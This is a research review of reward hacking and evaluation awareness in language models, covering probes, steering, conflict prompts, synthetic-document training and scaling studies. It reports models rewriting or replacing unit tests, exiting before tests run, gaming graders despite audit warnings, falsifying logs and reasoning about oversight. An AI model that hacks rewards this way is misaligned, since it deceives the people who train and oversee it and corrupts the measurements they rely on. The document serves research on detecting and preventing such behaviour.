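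Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a possible cause in the fine-tuning data. They used 444 safety prompts to measure how often Olmo's 32B models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning included such remarks. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO, and then rose about 1.5-fold during reinforcement learning. In a sample of safety prompts from the fine-tuning data, 21% of the example answers contained such remarks. Repeating the fine-tuning without those answers would test whether they also sharpen the internal distinction. The group cbai-eval-awareness, in *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, has published a replication of the first 100 fine-tuning steps with a checkpoint every 25 steps, which would help show when the change happens.

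The fall after DPO shows how easily explanations based on training data can go wrong. Of the preferred answers, 8% mentioned tests, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still lower than 21%. A commenter on *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* objected that DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so in a simple model these data should have raised the rate. The cause of the fall is still unknown.

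A probe would be especially useful in one of OpenAI's test scenarios. There, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples late in reinforcement learning, but in only 2.7% at deployment. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Searching for a list of words wouldn't reliably replace a probe, because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight as training went on.

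### Belief attribution during pretraining

None of these probes tests what a judge will accept. The closest evidence comes from false-belief stories, in which a character's belief differs from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on two finished models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could decode the character's belief separately from the true state of the world, and later work found that these representations improve with model size and instruction tuning. A grader with a wrong answer key also has a false belief, so a similar probe might decode what the grader believes.

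*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tracked this ability through the pretraining of Olmo2 and Pythia models by comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to the object's old and new locations. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in pretraining, well after the 13B model could report where the object was. Even then, they did better than chance on false beliefs only when the story used the word "thinks". Without it, they usually chose the object's real location.

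The 13B model also tended to attribute the false belief to the wrong character, sometimes predicting that the person who had moved the object would look in the old place. A probe for graders could fail similarly, by detecting that somebody in the prompt is mistaken but not who. The capital-city design guards against this if both graders appear in every prompt and only one of them marks the answer.

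Researchers have probed for truth across many more checkpoints. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a probe for whether the preceding text was true improved steadily through the training of Pythia-6.9B, while the model's recall of facts jumped early and then levelled off. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) probed 360 pretraining checkpoints of one model on five topics, including truthfulness, and found that probe accuracy rose early and then fluctuated.

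Researchers have probed for truth at many checkpoints, probed finished models for other people's beliefs, and run behavioural tests of those beliefs at many checkpoints. No published study appears to have probed a series of checkpoints for what a particular grader will accept, either in pretraining or while a model learns to exploit that grader. Work on when models begin to represent their users' beliefs is just as scarce.

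An experimenter could fill part of this gap by planting an exploit, saving a checkpoint every ten steps, and probing each checkpoint for acceptance by the grader. If the probe reaches its threshold at step 40 and the exploit reaches onset at step 80, the model had information about the grader before it began to game the score widely. If the exploit comes first, it probably spread as a fixed trick, and the model may have learned what the grader accepts from the rewards that followed. The experimenter has to fix both thresholds before training, and the difference between the two steps has to be larger than the variation between seeds.

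## Testing whether the model acts on what it represents about its evaluator

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If a prompt names a grader, the name affects the activations of later tokens. A probe may be able to recover what that grader accepts from those activations, even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. For example, a model that writes "{" on every problem could still represent all of the grader's errors in its middle layers.

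The step at which a probe first succeeds doesn't measure how much training the model needs before it acts on the representation. Suppose a model learned from its pretraining text how teachers mark exams, so that a probe for acceptance works before reinforcement learning begins. The reinforcement learning run doesn't have to create that representation, but it still has to connect it to the model's answers, which could take ten rewarded samples or ten thousand. To find out when answers begin to depend on the representation, an experimenter can change what the prompt reveals about the evaluator, change the activations directly, or change what the model learned about evaluators before the run.

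### Conflict prompts

In a conflict prompt, what the evaluator will accept differs from what is true or what the user asked for. In the capital-city quiz, the experimenter asks for the capital of Australia and varies only whether the grader accepts Canberra (Grader A) or Sydney (Grader B).

| Policy | Answer for Grader A | Answer for Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Canberra | Canberra |
| Fixed trick (always name the largest city) | Sydney | Sydney |
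| Gaming with an evaluator model | Canberra | Sydney |

A probe for acceptance could succeed on all three models, but only the last one changes its answer between the two versions. The useful measure is therefore how much the rate of an answer differs between them, since a high rate in one version could come from the fixed trick. If a model answers "Sydney" 70% of the time for Grader B and 10% of the time for Grader A, the difference is 60 percentage points.

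In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), the user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and metadata in the prompt hints that the other kind earns the reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint. The paper compares the o3 that OpenAI released with two checkpoints from before any safety training, one early and one late in the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities.

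The late checkpoint gamed more than the other two under every wording of the instruction. The wording changed the rates a lot, so the order of the three models is more informative than any single rate. Even when the experimenters encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning and followed it.

The experimenters renamed the reward field to test whether the model simply acts on anything conspicuous in the prompt. The model didn't follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but it followed "score" and "grade" more often as training went on. So the label's meaning mattered, although "evaluation" is not obviously something to minimise.

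Warnings had limited effect on the late checkpoint. It still gamed some of the time when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. It also did so when an audit was almost certain, and when the prompt stated that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat was probably a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

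In the comments on the post, one reader argued that only a model that cares about its score on the current task would reveal itself like this. The reply was that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to show its motive, and that a model with longer-term aims might behave the same way. Measuring which policy is easier to learn doesn't require settling this dispute, because both kinds of model would be using information about the evaluator.

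A more serious limit is that the model only has to read that information in the prompt. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the user wanted rather than code in the style the grader preferred. The paper's own conflict prompts hardly distinguished between two checkpoints of the o3 run, which reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%.

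### Reasoning about graders without acting on it

The o3 run also shows that models can reason more about their evaluator without changing what they do. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training contained no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

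In another test, the model fills in a private survey about future upgrades and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Over the run, the model reasoned about a growing range of possible rewards and hidden checks, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended about where it had started. Someone who only counted its remarks about graders would have inferred a large change in policy.

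OpenAI also reversed the incentive in a question-answering test. In the original version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the reversed version, a score below it would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the original version, where the model had a reason to underperform. This shows that the incentive affects the reasoning, but showing that it also affects the answers requires comparing scores between the two versions.

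### Changing the activations

Changing a model's activations tests whether a representation that a probe can read affects the output. In the earlier example, a probe with direction (2, 1) gave the activations (3, 2) a score of 8. Subtracting 1.6 times the direction leaves (−0.2, 0.4), which scores 0. The experimenter removes the direction this way at each token while the model writes, then compares the gaming rate with that of the unmodified model. Adding the direction instead should have the opposite effect. Removing a random direction of the same size is a necessary control, because any large disturbance can make a model worse at both honest work and gaming.

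Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked three directions during reinforcement learning on LeetCode problems. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could earn full reward by solving the problem or by rewriting `run_tests()`. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but mostly failed because they wrote checks that their own solutions couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models turned to honest solutions. They then returned to the exploit, replacing the checks with print statements, which always passed. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

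Wu and Tang derived each direction from 60 pairs of sentences on topics other than code and kept 20 more pairs for validation. The *shortcut* pairs contrast gaming a measure with doing the work, the *deception* pairs contrast hiding one's intentions with being open about them, and the *evaluation awareness* pairs contrast performing for an observer with attending to the problem. All three directions classified every validation pair correctly.

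Directions extracted again after training had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 to the originals. The concepts were therefore readable before reinforcement learning began, and training changed how strongly the models' answers expressed them. The average shortcut score closely followed the hacking rate as it rose, and stayed flat in control runs where the models couldn't rewrite the tests. It separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51–0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality. The deception score rose only modestly. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

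Wu and Tang take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as taking a shortcut. Their sentence pairs make that hard to establish. In one shortcut pair, both sentences mention an evaluator that checks for refusal keywords, but the plan in one is to insert the keywords and the plan in the other is to write a safe answer. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share, including the evaluator's existence, and leaves the intention to exploit it. The evaluation-awareness pairs are mostly about being watched or judged, and a model can represent exactly what a test script accepts without representing that it is being watched. None of the three directions isolates what the scorer will accept, so the flat score in Llama doesn't rule out that it has an internal model of the evaluator.

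The rise in the shortcut score could also result from hacking, since an answer that rewrites the tests may produce shortcut-like activations whatever caused the model to write it. Suppressing the direction gives better evidence of a causal role. When Wu and Tang removed its positive part while the models generated answers, the final hacking rate was 72.3% instead of 99.9% for Phi-4-mini, and 53.4% instead of 78.9% for Llama. Suppressing a random direction in the same way would show how much of that reduction is specific to shortcuts. Most of the hacking remained, so either the models had other ways to reach the exploit or one direction captures only part of the concept.

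Steering representations closer to the evaluator has had varied effects. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, steering a model away from the idea of automated grading made it much more likely to play a game fairly. Steering towards it made the model think about cheating more but not cheat more. Strong steering away also changed what the model took the game to mean, so the fairer play is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increased during training and that steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. This is evidence that the model used the representation, but a change in communication need not involve gaming.

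The effect can have the opposite sign. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced that behaviour. Both results make sense if the models act on what they expect the evaluator to want, since a safety test presumably rewards restraint and a game scorer rewards winning. An experimenter should therefore predict the direction of the change for each task before steering.

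### Changing what the model knows before training

An experimenter can also give a model knowledge about its evaluator, rather than alter its activations, and see whether its behaviour changes. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents. In the pro-hacking set, Claude always exploits its reward and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the anti-hacking set, Claude never does so and the environments are secure. Neither set demonstrates a hack. The sets contained 149.9 million and 92.3 million tokens respectively, but this difference probably mattered little, because most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

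The researchers trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that slightly encouraged gaming, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. A language model judged the answers. The last row of the table comes from a separate test, run after a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting.

| Measure | No documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
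|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about maximising reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about maximising reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to overwrite a Python test, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The XL model was the largest in an internal series, and results for two smaller models in the series were less consistent. The pro-hacking documents didn't increase hacking in the L model, and the anti-hacking documents didn't reduce it in the S model, which often failed to stay on task.

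The last row gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the documents lead a model to find an exploit. With 256 answers per training step, a model that attempts the exploit in 0.02% of answers would make its first attempt after about 20 steps, and one that attempts it in 0.09% would take about four. Only the model trained on pro-hacking documents succeeded in overwriting the test, in 0.03% of cases, or about once every 13 steps at that batch size. The prompts showed the grading code with comments describing its flaw, so the models had a strong hint in addition to what they learned from the documents.

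Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. After supervised training on conversations, or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, test overwriting returned to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning was 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Models trained on the pro-hacking documents still hacked slightly more under every post-training scheme, though some of these differences may be noise. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

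Some of the knowledge may have remained latent. Hu and colleagues gave other models supervised training, after which they reasoned little about reward, then trained them in an environment that rewarded both intended solutions and hacks. Hacking increased in all of them, and the models that had seen pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more than the rest. This doesn't show that those models learned to hack in fewer steps or from fewer rewards, as they would have if hacking were easier to reinforce in them.

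The documents also mix two kinds of information. "Anthropic's environments are vulnerable" is about the evaluator, while "Claude will always reward hack" is about the model itself. A model could hack more because it knows more about its scorer or because it imitates the Claude in the documents. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by describing only what others reward or prefer. They train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards a coding style such as list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other set these preferences are swapped. The documents give users the opposite preference because, if they described only the grader, a model that tries to please users might infer that users share the grader's preference and follow it for that reason.

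They applied this method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding tests grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. In a version about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
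|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplies the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The result also held in the log-falsification test, but all the evidence about changes over training comes from a single run.

Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better, and found that this didn't adequately explain the trend. The other gaps stayed stable, which supports their conclusion. But a later checkpoint might still have a clearer concept of a grader for the documents to modify. In that case, part of the increase would come from a better representation and only part from a greater tendency to act on it. Probing the same checkpoints would help separate these two causes.

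They also tested models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack by editing unit tests. The grader's average lead in the comprehensions test rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Since the documents never mention editing tests, training on one exploit apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general. They measured the models only before and after this training, so the results don't show whether the responsiveness developed before the hacking or because of it.

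### Does the evaluator model come before gaming?

An ordering test needs three points from the same training run: when a probe can first decode what the scorer accepts, when the model's answers to conflict prompts first depend on that information, and when the planted exploit reaches onset. The conflict prompts should involve graders whose flaws differ from the training scorer's, because a model that had only learned a fixed trick would seem to understand the training scorer well.

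| Order of events | Account it supports |
|---|---|
| Readable, then used, then gaming spreads | The model had a working evaluator model, which could have led it to the exploit |
| Readable, then gaming spreads, then used | The exploit spread as a fixed trick, and the model later began to act on information it already had |
| Gaming spreads, then readable, then used | Rewards for gaming taught the model about its scorer |
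| Gaming spreads, never used | A fixed trick was enough |
| All within the variation between seeds | Either one caused the other quickly, or something else caused both |

Fixed thresholds can make one measure appear to rise before another even when the two rise in proportion. Suppose a probe's AUROC rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 100 steps while gaming rises steadily from 0% to 80% of outputs. The AUROC passes 0.75 at step 50, but gaming doesn't pass 50% until about step 63. Comparing the steps at which each measure completes half of its own rise removes this bias, since both do so at step 50.

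Even a clear order of events doesn't establish a cause, so the experimenter should try to change when one event occurs and see whether the timing of the others changes too. To make the evaluator model develop earlier, they could train some copies of the network on documents about the scorer's flaw and others on equally long documents about an unrelated scorer. They would then have to equalise how often the copies produce the exploit, because the documents can raise that rate. If the informed copies still reach the onset of gaming after fewer rewarded exploits, knowledge of the evaluator makes gaming easier to reinforce.

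Experimenters can also make gaming start earlier without adding any knowledge. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the exploit took over sooner when the limit was lower. If the model's dependence on graders in conflict prompts also starts earlier by a similar amount, gaming is probably driving it. If the timing of that dependence doesn't change, the model's representation of its evaluator is developing for other reasons.

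Existing results are mixed on whether a network develops a model of its evaluator before gaming becomes common. In the o3 run, reasoning about graders and dependence on beliefs about them both increased while successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments, which is consistent with that order. Beigi and colleagues' finding that visible hacking appeared only alongside signs of an evaluator model is also consistent with it. In Wu and Tang's Llama runs, however, the exploit took over with almost no change in evaluation awareness, and most of the earliest exploits that EleutherAI examined followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting.

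The variety of scorers might explain the difference. The Llama model faced a single scorer that one trick could always defeat, so modeling the evaluator would not have increased its reward. A model trained in many environments gains more from working out what each one rewards. An experimenter could test this by training some copies against one flawed scorer and others against twenty scorers with different flaws, keeping the total number of rewarded exploits equal. If the explanation is right, the copies trained against twenty scorers should start responding to new graders in conflict prompts after fewer rewards, and the copies trained against one scorer might never do so.

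## What small experiments can show about frontier training

If a model with four billion parameters learns an exploit in fewer steps than honest work, a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) is most likely to do the same when four things are similar in both training runs: how often the starting model produces each policy, how widely it explores, how the scorer rewards each policy, and what kind of gaming the exploit involves. Published experiments suggest that each of these can differ enough to change the outcome.

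### Starting propensities and model size

The honest success rate matters as much as the exploit's starting rate. Under GRPO, an exploit becomes more common only while the scorer accepts it more often than the model's average answer. An exploit that works 70% of the time would become more common in a small model whose answers pass 10% of the time, but not in a large model that passes 80% of the time on the same problems. It would also become more common in the large model if the problems were hard enough to lower that model's pass rate to 10%. A small experiment should therefore match the honest success rate expected in the frontier run, even if that requires easier problems.

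Models of similar size can also start out with very different tendencies to hack. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models, and only two learned to hack without prior fine-tuning. EleutherAI's fine-tuned GPT-OSS model used exploits unprompted far more often than its Qwen model.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models of different sizes from one family on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds. In these small grid puzzles from 2017, the agent's reward can differ from a hidden score of what the designer wanted. The prompts give the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but not the goal. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, which is meant to lead it around a track, but it can earn the same reward by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that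 reduces the reward only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts the penalty.

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum and showed no gap between reward and hidden score. After training, all four used the Boat Race loop. The 7B and 14B models reached a reward of about 22 and ended with a hidden score near 0.

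Qwen2.5 models of four sizes all settled on the loop in Boat Race, but this result probably depends on what the models tried first and may not extend to models that start with a different policy. The Qwen2.5 models settled on the loop because they never sampled a full lap. Without any training, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should complete laps, and it earned an average reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Laps therefore earned about the same reward as the loop, so a model that already completes laps would gain little by switching. Nobody has tested this by training such a model in this environment.

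In Absent Supervisor, two of the three 7B runs reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14B figures were about 40 and 25. On these rounded figures the gap is 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14B. The two scores differ only when the agent takes the shortcut unsupervised, so the larger model apparently still took it about as often and improved in other ways. The 14B runs in this environment also stopped before training had converged, because of their cost.

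### Sibling models with different post-training

*Sibling models* share an architecture and pretraining data but differ in later training. Comparing them rules out differences in pretraining data, which can give a policy a head start and are one of the main obstacles to comparing models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. On identical tool-use tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The intervals don't overlap, but V3's is wide. If V3's true rate were at the top of its interval, R1-Zero's measured rate would be only about five times as high.

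The benchmark also gives rates for each of four kinds of task, but these are less reliable. For example, V3's rate on data-processing tasks is 0.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the ten instances of each kind that the paper describes. Even if an instance's six steps were counted separately, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

Other developers' models show the same direction, though most of these pairs are not true siblings.

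| Developer | Model less focused on reasoning | Exploit rate | Model more focused on reasoning | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0.6% | R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% | o3 | 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% |

Even the DeepSeek comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. V3 was also trained to follow instructions, which may have suppressed exploits that the base model would have used. R1-Zero reasons at length before acting, which gives it more chances to notice a shortcut. The benchmark's author, Kunvar Thaman, therefore calls the comparison observational. In the Anthropic pair, the newer model has the lower rate, so improved safety training could explain that gap.

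The comparison uses finished models, so R1-Zero's higher rate could mean either that the model needed few rewards to learn exploits or that it received a great many. Checkpoints from a single run come closer to distinguishing these explanations. The four o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received, but the model became more capable over the run as well as more responsive to graders.

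### What it took for models to find the exploits

In the best-known study of reward hacking in a developer's own training environments, the researchers had to help the models find the exploits. The study, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), used real coding environments from the training of Claude models. There were three known ways to cheat: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and altering the test report. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such exploits unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents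 about them. The models then learned to hack and also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat this on Claude because its weights and training environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, instead used open models and competitive programming problems with the same three exploits.

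| What told the model about the exploits | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them | learned to hack | learned to hack |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents | learned to hack | did not learn |
| Both | learned to hack | learned to hack |

After training on documents about the exploits, models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But without hints, they still almost never used the exploits before reinforcement learning. To get hacking during reinforcement learning, Golechha and colleagues also had to increase exploration by sampling more answers per problem and loosening the limit on how far one update could raise an answer's probability. Hacking became consistent only after they switched to harder problems,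 which they filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of them. The switch had the largest effect on the more capable models, as one would expect if honest success slows the spread of an exploit.

The table can't show why the two model families differed in the document-only runs. Golechha and colleagues started with Olmo models that had only been pretrained and GPT-OSS models that OpenAI had finished training. OpenAI's training may have made hacking rarer, or the documents may have had less effect on a finished model.

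GPT-OSS-120B can learn exploits without a prompt, despite its failure in the earlier experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints, in a varied set of coding environments. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. The environments offered more kinds of exploit, and Yudelson and Ivanov changed the mix during training to encourage exploration. Kimi started with a lower propensity to hack and was harder to train, and it never found an exploit in one environment.

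Encouraging exploration doesn't always help a model find the honest policy. In Absent Supervisor, Çağatan and Zhao tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The prompt delayed the model's use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for varied outputs had no effect, and a bonus ten times as large made the model incoherent.

The results of the two open-model studies also differ from Anthropic's on what else models learn when they learn to hack. Golechha and colleagues found misalignment in some runs and on some tests, while Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none. A developer who reproduces the hacking in a small model therefore can't assume that the side effects will match those in a larger one.

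### The scorer and the size of the model

Some effects of a flawed scorer hold across model sizes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with another language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the *exploitation rate*, which is the share of the scorer's newly accepted criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected. If the scorer newly accepts 100 equally weighted criteria and the three models all reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

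With the weak scorer GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate on medical questions started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the stronger scorer GPT-OSS-120B, the 7B model's rate stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Across these model sizes, the choice of scorer mattered far more than the size of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report repeat runs. The exploitation rate also measures how much of the new reward is undeserved, not the step at which gaming becomes common.

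Other results do change with size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among models that work with images, larger ones hacked less often, although the lowest rate, for a 32B model with the better of two reward designs, was still 11.9%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned deliberately flawed models on labels they had generated themselves. This reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with 7–20B models but in none of the roughly ten runs with 70B models, where hacking increased on average. Even with so few 70B runs, this reversal shows that an intervention that works on a small model needs testing on a larger one.

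Frontier scorers also change during a model's development, because developers can patch exploits they discover. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, restricting access to files, randomising intermediate outputs and checking steps more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant loss of honest success. A gap in learning difficulty between honest and gaming policies measured with the old scorer wouldn't apply to the patched one, because the easiest remaining exploit might be much harder to find.

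### Known exploits and unknown ones

Planted exploits are usually short and the experimenter knows how to detect them, whereas frontier agents work on long tasks whose flaws nobody has listed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* linked up to seven tasks together, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and increased sharply at five. Length alone would cause some increase, but a gradual one. An agent with a 2% chance of cheating at each step would cheat at least once in about 13% of seven-step chains. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. Most experiments on how easily a policy is learned use single answers, so they have no step like this.

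Long tasks also change what a reward reinforces. If an agent takes 200 actions and receives one score at the end, GRPO reinforces all 200, including those unrelated to the exploit. An exploit that took 400 rewards to learn when it was the whole answer could take many more when it is one action among hundreds.

Experimenters can also misjudge what kind of gaming they have built into an environment. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment with many kinds of test so that no single trick would always work. They expected models to have to reason about each problem, but both models found an exploit that worked on every problem. GPT-OSS, for instance, replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

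On new environments, the trained models attempted exploits more often than before training, but many times they gave up after their first idea or misunderstood what the scorer rewarded. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that training taught them a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model can show on one kind of task and not another. So even a precise measurement of how fast a model learns planted tricks may be only weak evidence of how fast it would learn to model its evaluators.

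Frontier models also begin training with more relevant knowledge than small models. Their pretraining text probably includes descriptions of graders, benchmarks and known exploits, and a large model can remember more of it. Researchers can seed an exploit in a small model so that it starts out using the exploit more often, but they set that rate artificially, and the seeded model doesn't gain the same background knowledge. Some frontier agents now try to work out how their evaluators work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked for days to get an evaluation's scorer to accept cheats.

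### Which claims carry over

Small experiments support claims about the direction of several effects. An exploit that earns rewards more often at the start tends to spread sooner, and harder honest tasks lead to more gaming. The second effect also appears in frontier models, since all 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used exploits more often on the hard versions of its tasks. Small experiments also support rankings within one training recipe, such as which of several seeded exploits will spread first. These are only tendencies, and the reversal at 70B is a reason to check them at each new scale.

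Predictions of onset times at larger scale have much weaker support. Deng and colleagues' simulator predicted onsets in a 4B model from runs of a 0.6B model, but frontier models are far larger. Mahmoud and colleagues found matching curves up to 32B, which is encouraging, but the curves don't include a separately trained honest policy, so they can't show whether the difference in how hard honest and gaming policies are to learn stays the same as models grow.

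No experiment supports the claim that gaming becomes easier than honest work above some level of capability. Hacking fell as models got larger in one study, stayed about the same in two, and depended mainly on later training in the sibling comparison. The "complexity threshold" beyond which models start to cheat in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is a level of task difficulty, not model capability. Greater capability makes both exploits and honest solutions easier to find, and which effect is larger probably depends on the task and the scorer.

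### A scaling study with predictions recorded in advance

The claim about onset times is the easiest to test further. An experimenter could use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which come from one family and have already been used in studies of reward hacking. At each size, they would run the three versions of an environment described earlier, in which only honest work earns the reward, only the exploit does, or both do.

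Small experiments could train models of several sizes under two conditions and measure the difference in how much training the honest and gaming policies take to learn. In the first condition, every model gets the same problems and starts with its natural rates of solving them and of using the exploit. In the second, the experimenter chooses problems that each model solves 20% of the time before training, and seeds the exploit so that each model uses it 1% of the time. If the difference between the policies changes with model size only in the first condition, differences in starting rates explain the change. If it also changes in the second, size affects how much a model learns from each reward.

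The study would take 240 runs, with ten seeds per setting for the three smaller models and five for the two larger ones. If GPU-hours per run grow linearly with model size, at the rate seen between Deng and colleagues' 0.6B and 4B runs, it would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, roughly two and a half times as many as theirs.

The experimenter would train the three smaller models first, then publish predictions for the two larger ones before training them. This table gives invented median onsets for the runs that reward one policy at a time. The honest onset falls by 20% each time the model doubles in size, and the gaming onset falls by 30%.

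| Model size | Honest onset (steps) | Gaming onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 100 | 200 |
| 3B | 80 | 140 |
| 7B | 61 | 91 |
| 14B (predicted) | 49 | 63 |
| 32B (predicted) | 37 | 41 |

Extending both trends puts the crossing point at about 55 billion parameters, above which gaming would take fewer steps. But that figure is extremely sensitive to error, since the crossing point would move to about 2.6 trillion parameters if the gaming onset fell by 25% per doubling instead of 30%. At 7B, the two rates give gaming onsets of 91 and 106 steps, a difference of about 17%. If runs vary as much as the hacking runs of Deng and colleagues did, medians of ten runs would differ by about that much by chance. Small models therefore can't locate the crossing point, even when the trend is real. At 32B, however, the two rates give onsets of 41 and 56 steps, which are far enough apart for five runs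 to start to distinguish them.

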